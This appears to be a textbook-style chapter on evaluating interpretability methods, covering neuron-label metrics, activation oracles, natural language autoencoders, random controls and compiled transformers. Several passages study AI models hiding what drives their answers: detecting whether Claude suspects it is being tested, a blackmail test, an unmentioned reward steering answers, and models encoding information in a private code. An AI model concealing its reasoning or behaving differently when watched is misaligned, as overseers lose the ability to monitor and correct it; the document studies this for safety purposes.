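Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for metrics that can at least detect when a label is too narrow or too broad. They took neurons with known or well-fitting concepts and listed the inputs that contain each concept. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the inputs from this list. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs. A usable metric should give a lower score in both cases, and they required this for more than 90% of neurons.

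Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (the Jaccard index), and the area under the precision–recall curve. The table gives the share of real neurons for which each metric's score fell. The last column shows how well each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones in a separate experiment on neurons whose correct labels were known. A result of 1 is perfect, and random guessing gives about 0.

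| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Correct above incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The top and bottom rows both use correlation, but on different inputs. Correlation is the best metric when the inputs are a random sample and one of the worst when half of them are those with the strongest activations. Bills and colleagues used the second kind of sample to compute simulation scores.

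Many detection scores use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen active input gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. AUC fails the extra labels test because most neurons and latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits those passages plus an equal number of inactive ones. A judge using this label wrongly accepts only one inactive passage in 999, so the average of its accuracies on active and inactive passages is 0.9995, while its F1 is 0.67. A detection test with random inactive passages can hardly distinguish this label from a perfect one. The test would need near misses, such as cities that aren't capitals when the latent is active only on capitals.

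Oikarinen and colleagues call passing both checks a minimum requirement, but a metric that fails one can still be useful. Precision fails the missing labels test but picked out correct labels almost as well as F1, probably because most of the incorrect labels described something else entirely rather than being slightly too narrow. Many of the known neurons also came from a network's last layer, where each neuron stands for one class, while a latent in the middle of a language model may have no single correct label.

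### Scoring the same latent twice

A label's score should also stay roughly the same when a researcher repeats the test with different but equally reasonable choices. Van der Ben and colleagues varied four of them: the corpus, the random draw of passages from it, the model that writes the label, and the label's wording. They used about 250 latents each from autoencoders for two language models, and included a fourth metric, purity, which checks whether a latent's high activations are limited to the labelled concept. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

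ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the choice changes, and about 0 if scores vary as much within one latent as between latents. Values below 0.5 count as poor. These results are for Apertus-8B, the larger model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
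| Random draw | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model writing the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label barely changes its score, except in fuzzing. Drawing different passages from the same corpus changes scores so much that those from one draw are almost useless for predicting those from the next. Scores also agree poorly between corpora, which is partly legitimate, since a latent for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. But under simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten on C4, both collections of general web text, overlapped less than random picks would. Someone who chooses a latent for its high score, perhaps to steer a model or build a detector, may be choosing one that scored well only because of the passages drawn.

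Van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that these scores are a poor basis for comparing autoencoder designs. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the design for less than 7%. The largest difference between two designs was moderate on simulation and almost vanished on fuzzing.

The problem is smaller for averages than the variance figures suggest, because random sampling affects each latent separately and its effects mostly cancel over 250 latents. The choice of corpus, however, can shift every score in the same direction, and average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. Readers therefore can't compare averages from papers that use different corpora, but a comparison of both designs on the same corpus in one paper is more likely to be valid.

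### Answering questions about activations

Newer methods train a language model to read activations directly, without a dictionary of latents. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives activations in place of some of its input words, along with a question such as "Is the model aware that it is being tested?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on questions with known answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text around an activation.

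An oracle can answer questions correctly without learning what the model was computing, so the obvious score, the share of correct answers, can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the main way this happens, called text inversion. Activations hold a lot of information about the words the model has just read, so the oracle can reconstruct the passage and answer from that. Suppose a user mentions "my husband" and we ask the oracle whether the model thinks the user is married. The oracle could recover the phrase and infer the answer itself, even if the model never made that inference. Training the oracle on the surrounding text teaches it to reconstruct text in this way.

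A fairer test uses questions whose answers aren't in the text. *Activation Oracles* tested whether the oracle could report information that a model had learned through fine-tuning and that the passage didn't state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to reduce the problem by training on better conversational data and on activations from several layers and positions.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, separates what an activation contains from what the oracle can express. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the activation may contain none, or the oracle may be unable to express a sign that is there.

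### Rebuilding activations from text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which were developed at Anthropic and need no questions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from these paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The score is explained variance, as for sparse autoencoders, and the versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

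This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both models on readable summaries. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. It fell much more when they rewrote the texts to remove contradictions. They attribute this drop to lost information, which seems right, but it also means that statements that can't all be true were helping the reconstructor.

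The verbaliser can also score well by summarising the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the original model's early and middle layers, so running a good summary of the input through those layers should produce a similar activation, even if the summary describes none of the model's computation. Another Claude model wrote the training summaries from the passages, without seeing any activations, and training on them gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final figure. That model was also instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at that point in the text, so the verbaliser learned to sound like an account of a model's thoughts before it was rewarded for accuracy.

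Its texts contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one text named a historical source that the passage never mentions. During training, the reconstruction score (explained variance) rose while the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat. The score does depend partly on truth, because deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims about general themes, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words, were more often right.

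The texts also became more informative in five tests with known answers, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given only the passage would probably do well on all five.

Their interventions are better evidence that the texts describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the text, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. Adding anything else related to mice might have had the same effect. In another experiment, the instructions rewarded even numbers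 but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made it give odd numbers more often, even though this edit didn't name the desired answer.

For some uses there is no correct answer to compare with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus suspected it was being tested without saying so. They counted a transcript as suspicious if the verbaliser's text for any of 50 sampled words referred to a test, and checked whether this measure moved when it should:

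- It was higher on most evaluations than in real use, where it flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations.
- It tended to fall when they rewrote evaluation questions to look more like ordinary requests.
- It rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested.

A method that only reconstructed the input could produce the first two results, because the wording of test questions suggests that they are tests. The third shows that the verbaliser responds to the activations themselves. None of them shows that the verbaliser mentions being tested at the right rate. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the verbaliser did.

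Question-answering oracles can also be unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle explained an answer about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) sets out Anthropic's view that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The company's interpretability team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use their measure of whether a model suspects it is being tested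 in future pre-release audits, but they advise scepticism about individual factual claims in the verbaliser's texts.

### A model's account of its own answer

Language models also explain their own answers, either afterward or in the reasoning they write beforehand. Researchers test these explanations by comparing them with the model's behavior.

In one test, the experimenter adds something to the input that changes the model's answer, such as a note that a professor favours option C, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. The score is the share of changed answers whose explanations do. Opus fails a version of this test in the experiment with odd and even numbers. It always gives an odd number when its instructions don't include the reward and almost always an even one when they do, yet it never mentions the reward. The result is fragile, since changing the size of the reward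 greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface. Someone also has to decide whether any reference to the professor counts as a mention, or only a statement that the note changed the answer.

A second test cuts the written reasoning short and makes the model answer. If the answer is the same after a tenth of the reasoning, the rest probably wasn't needed to reach it. But the reasoning could still be an accurate account of steps the model had already completed internally. The score also depends on how hard the questions are for that model. A more capable model can do more without writing anything, so it will change its answer less often and its reasoning will look less faithful on the same questions.

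CC-SHAP compares two attributions. It uses SHAP to measure how much each part of the question contributes to the answer, giving a list a, and how much each part contributes to the words of the explanation, giving a list e. The score is their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = (a · e) / (‖a‖ ‖e‖)

Suppose a model rejects a job applicant, and the name, qualifications and experience contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the decision. If they contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the CC-SHAP score is about 0.46, which suggests that the explanation plays down the name. But an explanation that gives lack of experience as the reason might still depend heavily on the name, only because it keeps repeating "Ms Larsen". The two sets of contributions could then match perfectly even though the explanation hides the same bias. CC-SHAP scores also depend, as SHAP values do, on what replaces the missing words.

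Tests that edit the input and tests that cut the reasoning short can easily rank two models in opposite orders. For example, one model might answer most questions correctly without written reasoning, and always mention when a hint changed its answer. Another might depend on its written reasoning for every answer but never mention hints. The first model would score better when the input is edited, and the second would score better when the reasoning is cut short. Each model's explanations reveal one influence on its answers, but a single faithfulness score would not show which one.

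## Random controls and simple rivals

Suppose a label for an autoencoder latent scores 0.90. This sounds good, but it means little until we know what a worthless label would score. Researchers can find out with a random control. They run the same procedure on something with nothing meaningful to find, such as a network with random parameters, and see how much of the score is left. If the control scores 0.70 and guessing would score 0.50, then

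share remaining = (control − guessing) / (original − guessing) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 50%

Half of the apparent success didn't need a trained network. What a control can rule out depends on what the experimenter randomises.

| Randomised | Example | What a large fall in the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Give the network random parameters | The score depends on what the network learned, not just on the input and the network's design |
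| The method | Fix part of an autoencoder at random values | The score depends on what that part learned |
| The explanation | Give every word a random importance | The metric separates this explanation from an arbitrary one |
| The labels | Replace the correct answers with random ones | The score depends on a real pattern in the data, not on memorising |

A random control is easy to beat, so a method also has to be compared with simple rivals, which are easier ways of doing the same job.

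### Saliency maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two such controls on saliency maps, which display pixel attributions as pictures. They first replaced an image classifier's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps match, they don't depend on how the images relate to their labels.

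Plain gradients passed, but Guided Backprop failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values as it moves back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model and also did well on one of Tomsett and colleagues' metrics. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions from gradient × input, the maps of the trained and random networks still looked alike. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

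A method can fail this test because of the images used. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each image, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably outline it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed the test on this task, highlighting both halves for an untrained network but, correctly, only the espresso for the trained one.

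Passing a randomisation test also proves little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method producing fresh random noise every time would score almost perfectly, because two noise images have nothing in common. The test therefore favours plain gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so the map still shouldn't highlight it.

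Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop did worse than three gradient methods on the randomisation test but clearly beat all three on a test that replaces parts of the image with a blurred copy. The randomisation test can give reason to doubt a method on a particular task, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

### Random labels for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy could mean that the network represents parts of speech, or that the probe has memorised each word's part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever the word is "walk", without using any grammatical information from the network.

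Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it appears, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

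Suppose a linear probe gets 96% accuracy on the real labels and 70% on the random ones, while a larger probe gets 97% and 92%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 5 points instead of 26, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

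The random labels are an imperfect control, because a probe can memorise a word's label only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the network's parameters were random. Selectivity therefore also depends on how clearly the network preserves each word's identity, and preserving it well can lower the score.

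The random task is also easier in one respect, because each word has only one label, whereas in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) therefore objects that the best possible model for the control simply memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity.

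### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested a large number of regions without correcting for it, so some passed by chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and should treat its explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher would run the method on many random versions of the network and compute

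p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. For p to fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05, the real network has to beat at least 96 of them.

They tried this with probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But no layer was significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT: at each layer, at least five copies matched the trained model. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.

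Despite these results, the other layers may still contain the information. A review that contains "superb" is probably positive, and a random network can preserve enough of the word for a probe to detect it. The test measures what training added, so a layer doesn't need to pass it if a researcher only wants to know whether the information is present.

Random networks test different things, depending on which parts are randomised. When Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model, they randomised its later layers but kept its trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones by a highly significant margin, but much of the geographic information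 in the last layer was already in the embeddings.

A random control can't distinguish between two explanations that both beat it. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input to A and B and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B is perfectly faithful under zero ablation. To separate them from the full circuit, an experimenter has to set A to 1 while the input is 0, as an interchange intervention would. The output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate such circuits.

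### Random explanations and random circuits

We can also use random explanations to test the metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with an example in which two metrics give conflicting rankings of four methods on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last and word omission (occlusion) first on sufficiency, but LIME ranked first and word omission last on the share of words one must delete to change the decision.

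To decide which metrics to trust, they paired explanations from standard methods with lists of random numbers and computed

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the metric scores the real explanation above the random one

Of six metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest diagnosticity, and the two that check whether the decision flips had the lowest. Low diagnosticity is informative because a metric that often gives the better score to random numbers is clearly a bad one.

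High diagnosticity is weaker evidence. Chan and colleagues assume that a real explanation is nearly always more faithful than a random one, and two of their methods, LIME and word omission, work by removing words, as comprehensiveness does. A list of positive and negative words made without reference to the classifier would probably beat random numbers too, so a metric could have high diagnosticity and still fail to distinguish a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

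Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use random circuits in the same way. They examined six published circuits. Two come from models compiled from known programs, and the other four are the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text such as the "Doctor Okafor" example. They first applied three strict tests:

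- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

The compiled circuits gave the expected results. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, Docstring passed only minimality, and IOI and Greater-Than passed none of the tests. A circuit passes equivalence and independence when the data don't show a difference, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

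The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random edges from outside it. But Shi and colleagues could still remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's without making them less faithful. The comparison with random circuits alone would not have shown this.

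When the replacement activations came from a similar sentence, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen with zeros as replacements. Damage from ablation is therefore a poor measure of a circuit when used alone, even with a random control.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Random networks are a particular problem for sparse autoencoders because the standard scores hardly fall on them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was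 wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

In a second control, they gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the labels scored close to chance. The metric can therefore detect when there is nothing to find, which suggests that there was something to find in the random transformers.

What they contained was probably the text. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, a random network will turn it into some other vector, but a fairly consistent one. Heap and colleagues show this for a single layer. Suppose the input is a sum of a few feature directions,

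x = Dz

where z says which features are active and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active in a random network's outputs as in its inputs, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder could recover these features and describe the random network correctly. In toy experiments, random networks' outputs were even easier to describe with few latents than their inputs.

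Latents in the random models tended to be active on one word or a handful, while those in the trained model became less tied to particular words in later layers. A latent that is active only on "the" is easy to label and will get an excellent fuzzing score, but it reveals nothing that the network computed. Heap and colleagues measured how closely a latent was tied to particular words by the entropy of its activity across words, which is low when one word accounts for most of the activity. They offer entropy only as a rough sign of abstraction. It can also be high for meaningless latents, as it was in the noise control.

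The result may also be specific to text. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A word is often a meaningful unit already, whereas a network has to work out a knight fork from the positions of several pieces. The matching scores for language models therefore show that a good average label score isn't evidence of learned computation. They don't show that the latents of trained models are spurious, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that they are.

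### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder. They trained three handicapped versions alongside normal ones:

- Frozen decoder: each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder learns as usual.
- Frozen encoder: the random weights that determine what each latent responds to stay fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
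- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns as usual.

In their main comparison, the handicapped versions score 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal autoencoder. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's editing test. Guessing scores 0.50 on the first two tests, and an edit that does nothing scores 0.50 on the third. The handicapped versions therefore achieve about 93%, 86% and just over 100% of the normal autoencoder's improvement over these baselines.

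However, each of these figures comes from whichever handicapped version did best on that metric. The table shows each version separately for the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma-2.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
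| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single version reaches both 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing. The frozen decoder does best on probing, but its advantage over an edit that does nothing is only about a quarter of the normal autoencoder's.

A control also has to randomise the part that the metric uses. Probing and label scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a good probing score for that version isn't very surprising. The version with a frozen encoder is the better control here. It kept 62% of the normal advantage on one-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

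That is still a lot for random weights. Part of the reason is that the test picks the best of the dictionary's 73,728 latents for each concept, and with so many, some will match by luck, as regions of the salmon's brain did. The activations also come from a trained language model, so even a random combination of them can carry information about, say, whether a text is in French.

The soft-frozen decoder is hardly a random control. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If the direction has length 1, its new component can be as long as √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and all of that component could point along a real feature. The latent would then have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

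Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but not one that has learned a good deal about it. Their own experiments with stricter limits suggest that the learned part matters for editing:

| Lowest cosine allowed | Longest new part | Editing |
|---|---|---|
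| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.562 |

Removing the last bit of freedom eliminates about two-thirds of the remaining advantage over an edit that does nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, a normal autoencoder's directions were still mostly near their starting values, although its explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. They infer from this that autoencoders score well without discovering new directions. It could equally mean that the soft-frozen version resembles a partly trained autoencoder, which should do fairly well.

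The comparisons are also less even than "matching" suggests. Across two language models and three layers, the normal autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version was run only three times, which is too few to treat the other results as ties. However, the headline gap of 0.03 on probing is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin's audit requires between two single runs. In the other two layers, the handicapped versions came close to the normal autoencoders on editing, but the normal autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so there was very little performance to match.

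A score of 0.90 on interpretability or 0.72 on probing doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder found the model's features, because much cruder dictionaries reach most of that score. The similar scores also don't show that a normal autoencoder's latents are as arbitrary as random ones, since two dictionaries can get the same score for different reasons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on autoencoders. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and comparing the two on each metric separately.

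Their test on artificial data is more direct evidence against relying on reconstruction, because they knew the correct features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

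Feature frequency partly explains the low figure. In the distribution they used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well by learning those without learning the rest. But frequency can't explain the result of their other experiment, in which every feature was equally common. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features there, with an explained variance of about 0.67, even though TopK showed the task was possible by recovering 99.9%. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions also came close to the normal one.

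### Simple rivals on outside tasks

Success at a practical task can be measured independently of the autoencoder. To make a model talk about bridges, for instance, a researcher could find a bridge latent and increase its activation, or ask for bridges in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025), a Stanford benchmark for steering language models, found that even simple baselines like prompting beat sparse autoencoders.

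When sparse autoencoders are used for probing, the obvious rival is a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce data and noisy labels. Autoencoders won on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it made autoencoder research a lower priority.

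Korznikov and colleagues cite all three as reasons to doubt that autoencoders find meaningful features. They are stronger evidence about usefulness than about faithfulness, because a prompt can steer a model very well without explaining anything about it, and an accurate list of the model's features might still be hard to steer with. But many people study autoencoders because they hope to monitor and control models with them, and for that purpose it matters that a prompt works better.

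One reply is that these comparisons start from a concept chosen in advance. A linear probe for harmful requests needs labelled examples of them, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and may find a pattern that nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Autoencoders also have practical uses with known concepts. For example, the company Goodfire has worked with Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm, on autoencoder probes that detect personal information.

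Discovery is harder to score because researchers have no list of unknown concepts to check against. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but they warn that a test of usefulness without a random control can also produce spurious findings. If an autoencoder suggests that a model treats polite requests differently, a researcher can test this by rewriting the requests and seeing whether the answers change. The evidence would come from that test, regardless of whether the autoencoder's dictionary was good or random.

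## Models with known circuits

Random controls show what a metric gives by default, but they can't show whether a method has found the right answer. Testing that requires a network whose circuit is already known. Circuits that people found by hand in trained models are a poor substitute. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI circuit in GPT-2, which researchers had often treated as the correct answer when testing automatic methods. Across 10,000 sentences, resampling some components outside the circuit changed the model's answer more often than resampling some of those inside it. Resampling the first layer's MLP, which is not in that circuit, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

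### Compiling a program into a transformer

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write its parameters directly rather than learn them through training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and other language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

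One program gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input "y x z x w", the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph. The input leads to a variable called is_x, which is 1 for "x" and 0 for any other letter, and is_x leads to the running share.
2. List every value that each variable could take.
3. Translate each variable into a component. Here an MLP computes is_x, and an attention head averages it over the positions so far.
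4. Assign the components to layers, so that each comes after those it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the parameters.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 encode the input and two hold the program's variables. Because a transformer alternates between attention and MLP layers, the model also contains one attention layer and one MLP layer that do nothing.

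Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their parameters are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to imitate this packing by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For the program that counts "x", six dimensions worked about as well as 14. A compressed model for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The source program was therefore no longer an exact description of the model. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement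 for a method, not a full validation.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Gupta and colleagues start from the other end and train an ordinary transformer until it follows a chosen algorithm. They usually take the algorithm from a compiled Tracr model. They match each working component of the Tracr model with a component of the new network, and leave some of the new network's components unmatched. Training then repeats three steps:

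1. Choose two inputs and one of the algorithm's variables. In both models, make an interchange intervention that copies the variable from the second input to the first. Adjust the new network to bring its output closer to the Tracr model's.
2. Choose an unmatched component and replace its activations with those from the second input. Adjust the network so that it still gives the correct answer for the first.
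3. Run the network without any intervention and adjust it towards the correct answer.

An older method used only the first and third steps, which don't stop unmatched components from affecting the output. *InterpBench* gives the example of an algorithm that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the matched component of the network outputs 3x + 2, two unmatched components output x and −x, and the network adds all three. Its answers are always right, and swapping the matched component always has the predicted effect. But swapping just one of the unmatched components changes the answer, which the second step penalises because the algorithm requires those components to have no effect.

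Gupta and colleagues made 86 such networks, 85 from RASP programs and one from a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They trained the 16 main ones until every swap gave the right result on a separate set of inputs.

These networks resemble normally trained ones much more than Tracr's do. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the parameters are distributed almost the same way as in a network trained normally on the same task. They also ran the discovery method ACDC at different thresholds and ablated everything it rejected. The resulting changes in accuracy were closer to those in normally trained networks than the changes in Tracr models were. However, the normally trained networks are tiny too, and each does only one task. The network for the IOI task has 6 layers of 4 attention heads, compared with 12 layers of 12 in GPT-2, which predicts all kinds of text.

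The training also guarantees the circuit only for the kind of intervention used during training. For three of the 16 models, the table gives the share of outputs that change when the experimenter ablates one component.

| Model | Component | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | In the circuit (median) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 29 | Outside it (highest) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
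| 4 | In the circuit (median) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 4 | Outside it (highest) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | In the circuit (median) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
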